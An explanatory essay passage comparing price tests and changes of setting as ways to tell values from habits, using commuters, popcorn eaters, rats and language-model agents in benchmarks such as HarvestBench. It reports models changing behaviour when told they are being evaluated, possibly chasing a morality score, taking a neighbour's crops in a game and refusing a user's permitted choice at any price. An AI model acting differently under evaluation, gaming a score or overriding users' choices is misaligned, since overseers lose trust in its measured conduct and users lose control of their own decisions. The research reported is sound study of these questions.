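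County figures cannot provide this comparison, and ordinary rain may be too weak a deterrent to provide it anyway. Even 7 millimetres, more than about nine in ten counties get on an election day, stops only about 0.4% of eligible voters from voting, most of whom were already close to not voting. Rain seldom stops people with a strong sense of duty, so it cannot show whether they would come back after missing an election.

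## What have price tests on AI agents found?

AI agents are in some ways easier to test than voters or commuters. An observer can offer an agent the same choice hundreds of times, changing only the price, and wipe its memory between offers so that one doesn't affect its response to the next. The agents in this section are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from vast amounts of text before anyone tests them, whereas the fruit-gathering agents of Mao and colleagues learned everything inside one small game. If a language model has habits, it acquired them in training, and the wording of its instructions can cue them.

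### Paying fuel to spare a pig

The most direct price test of this kind is HarvestBench, which Brazilek and colleagues published in September 2026 with results for nine models from July. Companies have released newer models since. Each model drives two tractors and has to bring in as much corn as it can. It picks a crop, and an autopilot sets off to collect it. When something blocks the way, the tractor stops, and the model can drive over the obstacle without using extra fuel, swerve round it using a little extra, usually 2 units, or leave the pasture, which uses more. In one example the tank holds 208 units. A fresh copy of the model makes each decision, with no memory of earlier ones.

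The obstacles are animals, rocks and hay bales. Hitting a rock wastes 10 units of fuel and dents the tractor. All nine models steered round rocks at least 99% of the time, so they evidently understood their options. Swerving round bales is the control behaviour, because driving over one carries no penalty and hurts nobody. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 70% of the bales it met but only 0.4% of the animals, so a general reluctance to hit things cannot explain why it avoided the animals. Such a reluctance could explain the behaviour of a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which avoided 99% of both and often wrote that it did not want to damage the bales.

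Brazilek and colleagues then varied the cost of swerving. They stopped at 8 units because above 10, avoiding a rock would cost more than hitting it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving cost 1 unit and 38.7% when it cost 8. Three identical runs of another model differed by up to 6.4 percentage points, so a rise of nearly 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers estimated elasticities for six models. Four of them (Terra, Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1) killed a clearly larger share of animals as the price rose. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini were compatible with no response to price. Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes killed fewer animals at a higher price than at a lower one.

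### One behaviour, two elasticities

Whether Terra appears sensitive to price depends on whether the observer counts the animals it killed or the animals it spared. A 1% rise in price increased the share it killed by an estimated 1% or more and cut the share it spared by 0.026%. It is the most price-sensitive of the six models by the first measure and almost perfectly inelastic by the second.

Both can be true for the same reason that the cyclist's bus use was elastic while her cycling was not. Suppose, in round figures, that as the price rises from 2 units to 8, the share of animals that Terra kills rises from 0.4% to 4%, and the share it spares falls from 99.6% to 96%. The price has quadrupled, killing has increased tenfold, and sparing has fallen by less than 4%. The estimate for killing is also imprecise, since Terra killed only 3 animals in 712 encounters at a price of 2, and two more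 deaths would have changed it a good deal.

Whether we count deaths or survivors even changes which model responds more strongly to price, Terra or Sonnet 5. Sonnet killed about 19% of animals at 2 units and 39% at 8. Terra responds more strongly if we count deaths, but Sonnet does if we count survivors, with an elasticity of roughly −0.2 by the same arithmetic.

Counting survivors is the better way to judge how firmly a model keeps to sparing animals, because sparing is the behaviour the test puts a price on. But this count makes any model that starts out sparing nearly everything look firmer, since its survival rate cannot fall by a large percentage until it kills a great many animals. It is safer to also report the change in percentage points, which was about 4 for Terra and 20 for Sonnet.

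### What the instructions changed

In all of these runs, the briefing said the crew's score depended on crops, teamwork and morality, but it did not define morality or mention animals. The price sweep evidently used this briefing too, because Terra's 3 deaths in 712 encounters come from it. The researchers also ran the game at the usual prices with a neutral briefing, which left out the morality criterion but was otherwise nearly identical.

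| Model | Bales driven over, morality scored | Animals driven over, morality scored | Animals driven over, neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70% | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 17.8% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 38.7% | 100% |
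| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

(Sonnet 5's last figure is not strictly comparable, because the model ran without its usual reasoning.)

Quadrupling the price of swerving raised Terra's kill rate by about 4 percentage points, while dropping the morality criterion raised it by 99.6. Based on the price results alone, sparing animals would have looked like one of Terra's firmest commitments. GPT-5 mini showed no clear response to price, but it went from killing one animal in twenty to killing nine in ten when the criterion was dropped.

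A much smaller change also had a large effect on some models. The briefing contained four points about driving, left over from an earlier version of the game. They said, for example, that every move burns fuel and that the tractor flattens whatever is in its path for free, apart from rocks. None was about animals. When the researchers removed these points in August, Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from about 18% to 3%, and Gemini's from 39% to 4%. Filler text of the same length did not raise kill rates as the driving points had, so the points were not just making the word "morality" less prominent in a longer briefing. Gemini mentioned morality in 65% of its reasoning about animals when the briefing included the driving points, and in 94% when it did not.

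The price sweep included the driving points, and those four leftover lines are largely why Sonnet's curve starts at 17%. Nobody knows how steep the curve would be without them.

Terra hardly reacted to the driving-points wording, and GPT-5 mini reacted only a little. These were also the two models that reduced the behaviour least as the price rose. But neither kept it up when the morality criterion was removed, so resistance to price in one setting did not predict whether the behaviour would persist in another.

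The models seem to have worked out from the morality criterion each time that they should swerve to spare animals, rather than doing so out of a habit cued by the word "morality". When the researchers switched off the models' reasoning but kept the criterion, Haiku's kill rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3% and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%. In people, old habits show most when there is little chance to think, so a habit of sparing animals would probably have persisted without reasoning. Instead, most of the sparing disappeared, which suggests that any habit the models had was to drive on.

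### Coins for letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether three Claude models would pay for what they said they liked. They first asked each model what it would most like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness. The researchers then placed the model in a virtual building with four rooms, each holding 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and belittling criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could go where it wanted.

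Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, everything was free. In the second, the model had an allowance of 200 coins. After reading four letters, it had to pay 20 coins to enter the favourite room, 10 for the coding or repetitive room and 2 for the critical room. In the third, the model instead earned coins for entering a room, with 2 for the favourite room and 20 for the critical room.

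| Model | Share of letters from the favourite room, free | With entry costs | With entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Tagliabue and Dung say that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 kept choosing their favourite room about 25% of the time, although Opus clearly chose it more often. They consider this a sign of strong preference, because the room cost ten times as much as the cheapest one and a shopper might have stopped choosing it entirely.

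Sonnet 3.7's results give a reason for doubt. The model showed no preference for its supposed favourite room when all four rooms were free, yet it read 27% of its letters there when that room was the most expensive, almost the same share as Sonnet 4. A model whose choices depended on neither the topics nor the coins would read about 25% of its letters in each room. Only Opus 4 stayed well above that share.

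The price was also a weak deterrent. A model paid on entering a room and could then read all 20 letters, although Sonnet 4 often paid again by mistake. On average, the models finished with 130 to 173 of their 200 coins. They read an average of 12 to 17 letters, but the shares include the four that each model read before the prices took effect.

The models had no reason to save coins, as Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge, and no basis for judging how many counted as a lot. The chance to earn coins still strongly affected some of them. Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the critical room, often without reading anything, and ended its ten-minute sessions with an average of 1,150 coins it had no use for. Tagliabue and Dung warn that a model may regard what people would call a cost as neutral or even welcome.

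### How wording moves the estimates

Other researchers have measured what models are willing to pay when they choose for users. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between pairs of hotel rooms in Hong Kong for a traveller. From 240 choices, they estimated how much each feature affected the models' decisions relative to price. If a harbour view raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's chance of choosing a room as much as a HK$264 discount did, its willingness to pay for the view was HK$264.

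Swapping the order of the two rooms changed GPT-4o's estimate for the view from HK$116 to HK$365, and Llama 3.3's from HK$511 to HK$193. Gemini's fell only to HK$241. Paraphrasing the question also made little difference to Gemini's estimate, but it made some of Llama's negative, which would mean paying to avoid the view. Adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled Gemini's estimate and more than quadrupled the other two.

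A description of the traveller had the largest effect. Gemini would pay HK$849 for access to the hotel's club when it knew nothing about the traveller, but HK$92,562 for a business traveller whose company was paying for everything. Willingness to pay is the weight of a feature divided by the weight of the price, so the second figure is very large because the price hardly affected the choice. It does not show that the model valued the club that highly. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room, and the researchers could not estimate a price.

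These shifts are not necessarily a fault, since a good travel agent would also spend more of an executive's money than of a backpacker's. The effects of order and paraphrase are harder to justify. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in the indifference prices of older models. GPT-4o required €5.32 to make a user wait an hour, but only €2.49 if the user asked in the first person. Llama 3.3 accepted about €1 in English but refused €1,000 in Chinese.

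*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports shopping experiments with 17 models, in which price had a much stronger effect on their choices when the products had equal customer ratings. The models seemed to look at ratings first and turn to price when ratings did not settle the choice.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, help explain why the estimates vary so much. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models nearly always ranked investments consistently, and did not favour one that offered a lower return at a higher risk. But when two investments were identical, most models strongly tended to choose by position in the list. Adding a third, plainly worse investment also changed the odds of a model choosing one of the first two over the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude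 that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not, and that this instability affects its choices only when it is nearly indifferent.

A test that looks for an indifference price therefore measures models at the point where position matters most. Position is easy to correct for, because it acts like the habit term h in the model of agents A and B. If listing the behaviour first adds h in its favour, the indifference price is v + h/b. Listing it second reverses the effect and gives v − h/b, so the average of the two prices is v. For example, a model that pays up to €5 in one order and €3 in the other has a corrected price of €4. Buchanan and Foster make the same kind of correction by presenting each pair in both orders.

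A price test also assumes that a model becomes steadily less likely to keep a behaviour as the price rises. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests something close to this with sets of seven outcomes, ordered from worst to best. One set runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of someone's life, each lasting ten minutes. Models choosing between two outcomes from the same set picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The models also chose between each outcome in a set and a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator from death. They should have chosen the outcome at least as often with each step up the set, but on average this held in only 59.5% of comparisons.

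That figure may exaggerate the incoherence. In the alligator example, the model made each choice 20 times, and an option it picks half the time on average will often come up 8 times in one set of 20 and 12 in the next. *Incoherent Values?* also reports large differences between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring as high as 80.1%. A single reversal in a model's price curve is still weak evidence that the price has reached a threshold.

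### A model that ignored the cost in one game

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied whether an agent will pay to protect another agent from a mistake. In a two-player game, each agent must choose from a list with one hidden unsafe option. Only the other agent can identify that option, by paying a fee, and can then post a warning. An agent that pays the fee also gives up the chance to answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35.

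When Anthropic's Fable 5 played both sides, it made the check much less often as the fee rose, from 55.6% of the time with no fee to 5.6% at 0.15 and 0% at 0.40.

In a second experiment, Fable played with a scripted partner that always acted correctly on a warning. Malenfant varied both the fee for checking and the share of the team's reward that went to the model. A model that checked gained its share but gave up the fee and the 0.35 it could have earned elsewhere. With a fee of 0.10, for example, it came out ahead only if its share was above 0.45. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely, never checking when it stood to lose 0.05 and always checking when it stood to gain 0.05. Fable checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so would reduce its reward, and changing the fee had no clear effect.

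Fable understood the payoffs, because it correctly answered every question about which choice would earn it more. In its reasoning, it sometimes accepted the loss and prioritized keeping its partner from the unsafe option. An observer could therefore have judged the same model mercenary or selfless, depending on the experiment.

One possible explanation is that checking achieved something only in the second game. In the first game, where Fable played both sides, the team failed at every fee, even zero, whereas in the second, with the scripted partner, a check always led to success. A model acting to keep its partner safe would have had good reason to pay in the second game and little reason in the first. The experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a guess, but it matches what Wyss and colleagues found in people, who gave up more money when doing so prevented more emissions.

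An agent can also ignore a price for reasons unrelated to its values. *AllocBench* (2026) measures how well agents decide when to build a tool for later use. In one condition, Claude Haiku became less inclined to build a tool straight away as the price of building rose. When it had to write code as part of the task, the price did not affect its timing. Haiku had probably lost track of the price while writing the code, so the result is not good evidence that it places a special value on building tools.

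### What counts as a cost to a model?

Using fuel to swerve in HarvestBench had little or no effect on what a model had to achieve. No tractor ever ran out of fuel, and Terra harvested more corn than any other model while sparing almost every animal. The models' care with rocks doesn't establish that fuel mattered to them, because the briefing also told them that rocks were worth steering around.

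The briefing also included an instruction not to waste time or fuel. When Sonnet 5 decided whether to use 8 units of fuel on a duck, it was weighing the instruction to behave morally against the instruction to save fuel. The price curve shows how it balanced the two, but not whether Sonnet has anything of its own to give up, or what it would give up for an animal if it did.

A price test requires only that the agent avoid the cost when nothing else is at stake. We don't have to know whether a model feels a loss, just as experimenters don't have to know how a rat feels about pressing a lever. An observer can check for this avoidance beforehand by offering the model two routes that are identical except that one uses 2 more units of fuel, without instructing it to save fuel. If the model doesn't reliably take the route that uses less, fuel is not a suitable cost for the test.

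Work may be a better price. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative. The paper reports that training objectives do not explain this preference for leisure. An observer could use the preference by letting a model spare a pig only if the model then alphabetises another 50 words, and raising that number until the model drives on instead. This is similar to experiments in which rats must press a lever for a reward.

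Another option is to make the behaviour reduce whatever the model's instructions tell it to maximise. Brazilek and colleagues suggest tying what the model loses by sparing an animal more closely to the number of crops delivered. The loss would then matter under the model's instructions, but the test would also measure how far the model will depart from them.

### Refusals and scores

Mixtral 8x22B, one of the older models that Cedro and colleagues tested, would not let a user accept a painful electric shock for any sum up to €1,000, even at 10% of the user's pain tolerance. But it would leave the user hungry for an extra hour in exchange for less than 10 cents. The refusal may express a sacred value, or the model may have learned in training to decline anything that involves hurting people. Such training would be a fifth source of flat responses, in addition to the four that the vegetarian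 example illustrated.

An observer could tell the two apart by offering a mild shock that spares the user a severe one. A model that cares about the user's pain should accept, whereas one that has learned to refuse requests about pain should still refuse. Filters outside the model can cause similar confusion. Brazilek and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 5 because a content filter left 26.5% of its encounters with animals unanswered. If they had counted only deaths, the model would have seemed to be choosing to spare the animals in those encounters.

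Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards two preset attitudes to risk, and its choices then matched both targets closely. A consistent response to price is therefore easy to train into a model. That training does not in itself rule out a value, since people also learn their values from others.

Another worry is that the morality criterion may lead a model to pursue a score. Haiku reasoned that hitting one pig was something "a genuinely moral agent would avoid", which could express concern for the pig or for the score. When the researchers explicitly told the models that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, Sonnet's kill rate fell from 19% to 0.6% and Haiku's from 7.5% to 0.4%. Telling them only that the shift was an evaluation roughly halved Sonnet's rate and made no clear difference to Haiku's.

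The models' treatment of the neighbour's field does not fit either explanation well. The neighbour's corn was closer to the barn than their own, and every model took some of it. A model that wanted to be good, or to get good marks for it, should have left that corn alone, but scoring morality did not clearly reduce the theft. The game presented hitting an animal as an explicit choice with a price on each option, but listed the neighbour's crops among the other destinations. Scoring morality may have influenced the models only when the game made the moral choice explicit.

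Behaviour is therefore most informative when the score doesn't reward it. Under the neutral briefing, where sparing an animal earned nothing, Sol swerved round 15% of animals but only 1% of bales. This small difference is better evidence of unprompted concern for animals than Terra's near-perfect record under the other briefing. It is also surprising, because Sol had seemed merely cautious about everything.

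Sol may still have been protecting the farmer's property. When the score included morality, all nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. A stricter test would put only wild animals that don't harm crops in the pasture, leave morality out of the briefing, and require tedious work for each swerve.

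## Does varying cost work better than changing the setting?

In HarvestBench, leaving morality out of the briefing changed the behaviour of most models far more than raising the cost of swerving did. A popcorn experiment allows a similar comparison in people, because it varied both how good the popcorn was and where they ate it.

### Stale popcorn in two rooms

Psychologists gave free popcorn to 98 people who were about to see a film at a campus cinema, and to 60 others, recruited with flyers, in a nearby meeting room. In both rooms, they randomly gave each person popcorn that was either an hour old or a week old. The cinema group watched 15 minutes of trailers and the other group watched music videos. The psychologists weighed each box before and after. To measure habit, they also asked participants how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

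They then estimated how staleness changed the share of the box that people ate, in percentage points:

| Popcorn habit | Cinema | Meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | −30 | −11 |
| Moderate | −20 | −17 |
| Strong | −10 | −23 |

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as anyone, but at the cinema they ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale. The estimated drop was 9.72 points, but a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 16% of the time if staleness made no difference (p = 0.162). In the meeting room, they ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh, a drop of 23.17 points (p = 0.001). Being in the cinema seems to have kept them eating popcorn they didn't like.

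This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that staleness had no effect on strong-habit eaters at the cinema. Given the margin of error, the true figure for them could be anything from a drop of 23 points to a rise of 4, so it could be as large as the drop in the meeting room. The test of whether habit and room together changed the effect of staleness gave p = 0.043, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. By the estimates in the table, more than half of that combined effect comes from people with weak habits, who were put off by staleness much more in the cinema than in the meeting room. Habit does not explain that difference. People were also not randomly assigned to the rooms.

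Making popcorn stale also lowers the reward for eating it rather than raising the price. Someone can chew stale popcorn while watching a trailer, but having to pay 50 cents a handful would interrupt the eating.

A second experiment came closer to raising the cost. The researchers gave 89 people at the cinema boxes with a handle that kept one hand busy, so some had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use. Strong-habit eaters who used their usual hand ate at least as much stale popcorn as fresh. Those who used the other hand ate about 13 points less when it was stale, though this result was borderline (p = 0.063). Eating with the other hand takes a little extra effort, which may have been enough to make them respond to the taste. If so, even a very small cost can interrupt the habit an observer is trying to measure.

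Changing only the setting or only the freshness would have been less informative. Strong-habit eaters who got fresh popcorn in the meeting room still ate a little under half the box, so an observer who only moved them might have concluded that the behaviour mostly survived the move. An observer who only served stale popcorn in the cinema might have thought that they didn't care whether it was fresh, although in the meeting room they did.

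### Students and house-movers

Outside the laboratory, most evidence about changes of setting comes from people who were moving anyway. Wood, Tam and Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, followed 115 students who transferred to a new university. A month before the move and a month into the new semester, the students reported how often they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television. They also reported where they did each activity, whether they did it with others, whether their roommates did it too and how much the circumstances had changed overall.

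Wood and colleagues tested three behaviours against four kinds of change. In seven of the 12 tests, one of them borderline, strong habits depended on circumstances staying the same, as they had predicted. Students who had regularly exercised in one kind of place, such as a gym, kept it up if they could use the same kind of place after the move. Among students with strong exercise habits, intentions predicted exercise for those who noticed a lot of change, but not for those who noticed little. This supports the idea behind the setting-change test, that a behaviour reflects what people want more closely once its cues are gone.

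The study also shows how hard it is to know which cues to remove. Having company mattered for newspaper reading but not clearly for exercise. Wood and colleagues had also asked about breakfast, but could not tell what prompted it until students told them that the time of day was a common cue. A habit cued by the time of day can survive any move, because that cue is present everywhere.

Moving also changed what the students wanted. They became keener to read a newspaper, probably because the new university had a popular student paper, and less keen to watch television, perhaps because they had more work. Their intentions to exercise before and after the move were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.13). These shifts do not explain why the move disrupted strong habits more than weak ones. But because of them, an observer who saw a student give up television could wrongly conclude that watching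 it had only ever been a habit.

Studies of commuting ask whether moving house lets people act on their values. Verplanken, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Context change and travel mode choice*, surveyed university employees. Those who cared about the environment and had recently moved drove to work less often than those who cared about it but had not moved. Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina (2016), in *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change*, found a similar pattern among 18,053 people in the United Kingdom. Their estimates of the chance that someone commutes alone by car, allowing for age, income and other characteristics, were as follows:

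| Time at current address | Weaker environmental attitudes | Stronger environmental attitudes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 47% | 13 points |
| 12 months | 63% | 55% | 8 points |
| 10 years | 66% | 61% | 5 points |

The gap shrinks with time but does not vanish, so attitudes seem to matter a little even for people who have commuted from the same house for a decade. Thomas and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they could not see how anyone travelled before moving. They cite a finding that 87% of British households think about travel when they move. Someone who cares about the climate may therefore stop driving because they chose a house near a railway station, not because the move broke a habit.

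Haggar, Whitmarsh and Skippon (2019), in *Habit discontinuity and student travel mode choice*, questioned 250 students before and after the break between academic years, when 153 of them moved house. Moving was associated with more walking and cycling, but plans the students had made beforehand accounted for the whole association. The researchers found no evidence that students' values affected how much the movers changed their travel. They could have missed a small effect, because they recruited fewer students than they had aimed for and 73% already walked or cycled at the start. Still, the result weakens the claim that moving house itself brings values to mind.

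The British Department for Transport's *Moments of change* gives another explanation: people change their behaviour at such moments mainly because their motivation changes for a while. A new commuter may cycle for three weeks out of curiosity about the canal path.

The evidence from rats is cleaner because rats don't choose where they move. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats practised pressing a lever until they kept pressing even after the researchers had spoiled the food. When the researchers put them in a different box, the rats still pressed, but they pressed less if the food had been spoiled. The habit depended on the old box, but the rats' ability to press for the sake of the food carried over to the new one.

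This is a problem for the setting-change test. A rat that pressed the lever from habit in the old box presses it in the new one to get the food. A behaviour that survives a move therefore shows at most what sustains it in the new place. The cyclist might ride in another city because she thinks it worthwhile, even though she rode at home for years out of habit.

### The two tests side by side

| | Changing the setting | Raising the price |
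|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The price, if the observer can match it | The cues, apart from news of the price |
| A habit that wrongly passes as a value | Breakfast at eight, because its cue is the time of day | A routine that costs less than the effort of overriding it |
| A value that wrongly fails | A judge's impartiality, which applies only in court | Concern for the climate, if a clean bus is cheaper |
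| What testing can disturb | Information, company, opportunities and plans | Attention, and what the act means |
| What the observer learns | Whether the behaviour survives | How much the agent will give up for it |

Varying cost is easier to control than changing the setting. An observer can raise a toll by 50 cents and lower it again, but cannot move someone half a city away. The observer can also put the same prices on a control behaviour. A toll needn't change the agent's other reasons as much as a move does, and some incentives seem not to change them. Zeiske, van der Werff and Steg (2021) studied commuters who had a free public transport card. The commuters' intentions to use public transport were stronger while they had the card than later, but the researchers found no sign that the card had reduced their intrinsic motivation to use public transport.

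But varying the cost can't distinguish agents A and B, however many levels are tested, whereas removing the cue can. A well-chosen change of cues is therefore the better way to tell a value from a habit, while varying the cost is better for finding out how strongly the agent is attached to the behaviour. Few real moves change only the cues. A new job in another town removes the hall and the bicycle, but it also brings new colleagues, a different salary and perhaps a steep hill.

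Both tests can also change what they are meant to detect. In experiments Bouton reviews, an unexpected type of food was enough to make habitual lever pressing goal-directed again. In *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, many rats that had been seeking cocaine out of habit became goal-directed once seeking it also brought electric shocks, but this happened only in rats that were sensitive to punishment. A price rise may likewise make one person reconsider a routine while another carries on as before.

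A new setting can make deliberate behaviour look habitual. *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* describes rats that learned to press levers for two foods in one place. When the researchers tested them in another place, where the rats had previously eaten junk food, their pressing was more habitual.

### Measuring the price in both settings

Turner and Balleine (2023) argue in *Stimulus control of habits* that to confirm a habit, researchers need to show that a cue controls the behaviour and rule out that the animal is working for the outcome. Their rats learned two responses, each with its own cue, that earned the same reward. After the researchers devalued the reward, the rats kept making the response that matched each cue, which met both requirements.

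The closest real-life equivalent with a price is an experiment in Copenhagen, in which Thøgersen (2009) gave a randomly chosen group of car drivers a free travel card for a month. The card increased the use of public transport only among drivers who had recently changed their home or workplace, as we would expect if habit had kept the others from considering the offer. However, drivers who have lived and worked in the same places for years may already have tried the bus and have good reasons to prefer the car. Four months after the experiment, drivers who had received the card used public transport no more than those who had not, which suggests that most preferred the car for reasons a free month did not change.

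Gravert and Collentine (2020), in *When Nudges Aren't Enough*, studied over 14,000 people in southern Sweden who had just moved. Offering four free weeks on public transport instead of two raised the share who responded by 16%, from a base of 42.8%. Telling people that 72% of their neighbours used public transport made no difference. So people who have just moved do respond to price, but we can't tell whether moving made them more responsive, because the study didn't include people who hadn't moved.

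A better design would measure the agent's indifference price in the old setting and again in a new one that lacks the cue. In the model of agents A and B, the first measurement gives v + h/b and the second gives v, if the move leaves the value unchanged. The difference, h/b, is how much of the original price was due to habit. Checking only whether the behaviour survived the move would not reveal this amount.

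The design needs some precautions:

- The alternatives, the agent's budget and the ordinary cost of the behaviour should be as similar as possible in the two settings.
- The observer should also measure an equally old control behaviour in both settings. If its indifference price falls after the move, the move has evidently disrupted old routines. If it doesn't fall, the move may have been too slight to test anything.
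- The new measurement should come early. In a study that Thomas and colleagues cite, people took a median of 66 days to form a stable habit, and some took only 18.
- A final measurement back in the old setting, as in raise-and-restore designs, helps to show whether the agent's tastes have drifted in the meantime.

The results can then form one of these patterns:

| Indifference price | Best reading | Strongest rival |
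|---|---|---|
| High in both settings | The agent values what the behaviour brings | A craving, or a habit whose cue came along |
| High only in the old setting | A habit tied to the old cues | A value that applies only in the old setting |
| Low in both settings | Neither a strong value nor a strong habit | A strong value that a cheaper alternative serves just as well |
| Refusal at every price in both settings | A sacred value | A rule that the agent has never questioned |

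If someone will give up a lot for a behaviour only in its original setting, their other behaviour can help show whether it expresses a value specific to that setting or a habit. Suppose a nurse gives up a lot to keep patients' secrets at work but gossips about her neighbours. If she also locks away patients' files, challenges colleagues who talk about patients in the lift and can explain why patients are different, she probably holds confidentiality as a value in her job. If she keeps secrets only on the ward where she trained and can't say why that ward is special, habit is more likely.

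If an agent's indifference price is low in both settings, the alternative should be changed next. Someone who stops cycling at a toll of €1 because the bus is equally clean might pay €6 to avoid driving. If the agent won't give up the behaviour at any price, there is no indifference price to compare, and the changes described for the four vegetarians would reveal more than a change of setting.

A person might also be willing to sacrifice little for a behaviour in the old setting but much more in the new one. This could happen to people like Verplanken's employees, if years of driving had kept them from acting on their concern for the environment. Someone who measured only in the old setting would then miss that value.

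### Three months at the branch office

Suppose the cyclist is about to spend three months at a branch office in another city. The figures are invented. Each evening for the last four weeks at home, her employer messages her an offer of between €0 and €8 to take the bus the next morning. Turning down €4 to cycle costs her as much as a €4 toll, and her indifference price is still €4.

In the other city, the employer lends her a bicycle and finds her a flat where the ride is about as long as before and the free bus is about as good. The bicycle is in a courtyard instead of the hall, the route is new, and she doesn't set an alarm. The evening offers continue for the first four weeks.

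The control behaviour is buying a cinnamon bun on the way to work, which she has done every morning for six years. The chain that sells the buns has branches in both cities. The employer also makes her varying offers to go without the bun.

| | Indifference price at home | Indifference price in the new city |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | €4.00 | €3.50 |
| Cinnamon bun | €3.00 | €1.00 |

The price of the bun has fallen by two-thirds, so the move did disrupt an old routine. The price of cycling has fallen by only an eighth, from €4 to €3.50. If she were like agent B, it would have fallen to €1.

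Twenty mornings may be too few to support this conclusion. In the model, the standard error of an indifference price is at best 1/(b√(n/4)), where n is the number of choices. If b is 1 when prices are in euros, 20 choices give a standard error of at least 45 cents, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of at least 63 cents. The fall of 50 cents could therefore be due to chance, but it may also partly reflect habit, although a fall of €3 would probably have been detected.

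Her price is high in both cities, but this could be because some cues, such as the time of day and her helmet, stayed the same. The time of day probably doesn't explain it, since the bun was also a morning routine and that habit weakened considerably. A cue specific to cycling, such as the helmet, could still explain it, and the employer could test for this by lending her a different one.

The evening messages are a more serious worry. They make her plan the next day's journey, which may have weakened her habit before she left home, so the design is likely to underestimate habits. Her earlier travel would not settle this, because with no toll and no offer she cycled every day, as both a committed and a habitual cyclist would. The design can show that she has a reason to ride when she thinks about it, but not how often she thought about it before the messages began.

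To find out her reason, the observer can change what her cycling achieves. For the remaining eight weeks, the city alternates weekly between its old diesel buses and new ones that cause lower emissions than cycling. If she rides for the climate, her indifference price should be close to zero in the weeks with clean buses. Instead, it is €3.60 in the diesel weeks and €3.40 in the others. With 20 mornings of each, the true drop could be as large as €1.50, but it is very unlikely to be the full €3.60.

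The observer concludes that habit plays a small part in her cycling once she stops to think about it, and that she rides mainly for a reason other than the climate, such as exercise. She may still care about the climate, and might show it by giving up meat or flying less.

Her choices also don't show that she would stand by her reason. Suppose she rides because a former partner used to mock her weight, and she still feels ashamed all day if she takes the bus. The shame would be just as strong in the new city or when the buses were clean, and avoiding it could easily be worth €3.50 a morning to her. Yet she might think, when calm, that there is nothing shameful about taking a bus and wish she could stop feeling this way.

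Her prices would then match those of a woman who loves cycling and is glad she does, in both cities and in every week. The second price, what each would pay to lose the urge to ride, might distinguish the two women. Someone would still have to ask her whether she thinks the riding is worth doing, and give her time to change her mind.
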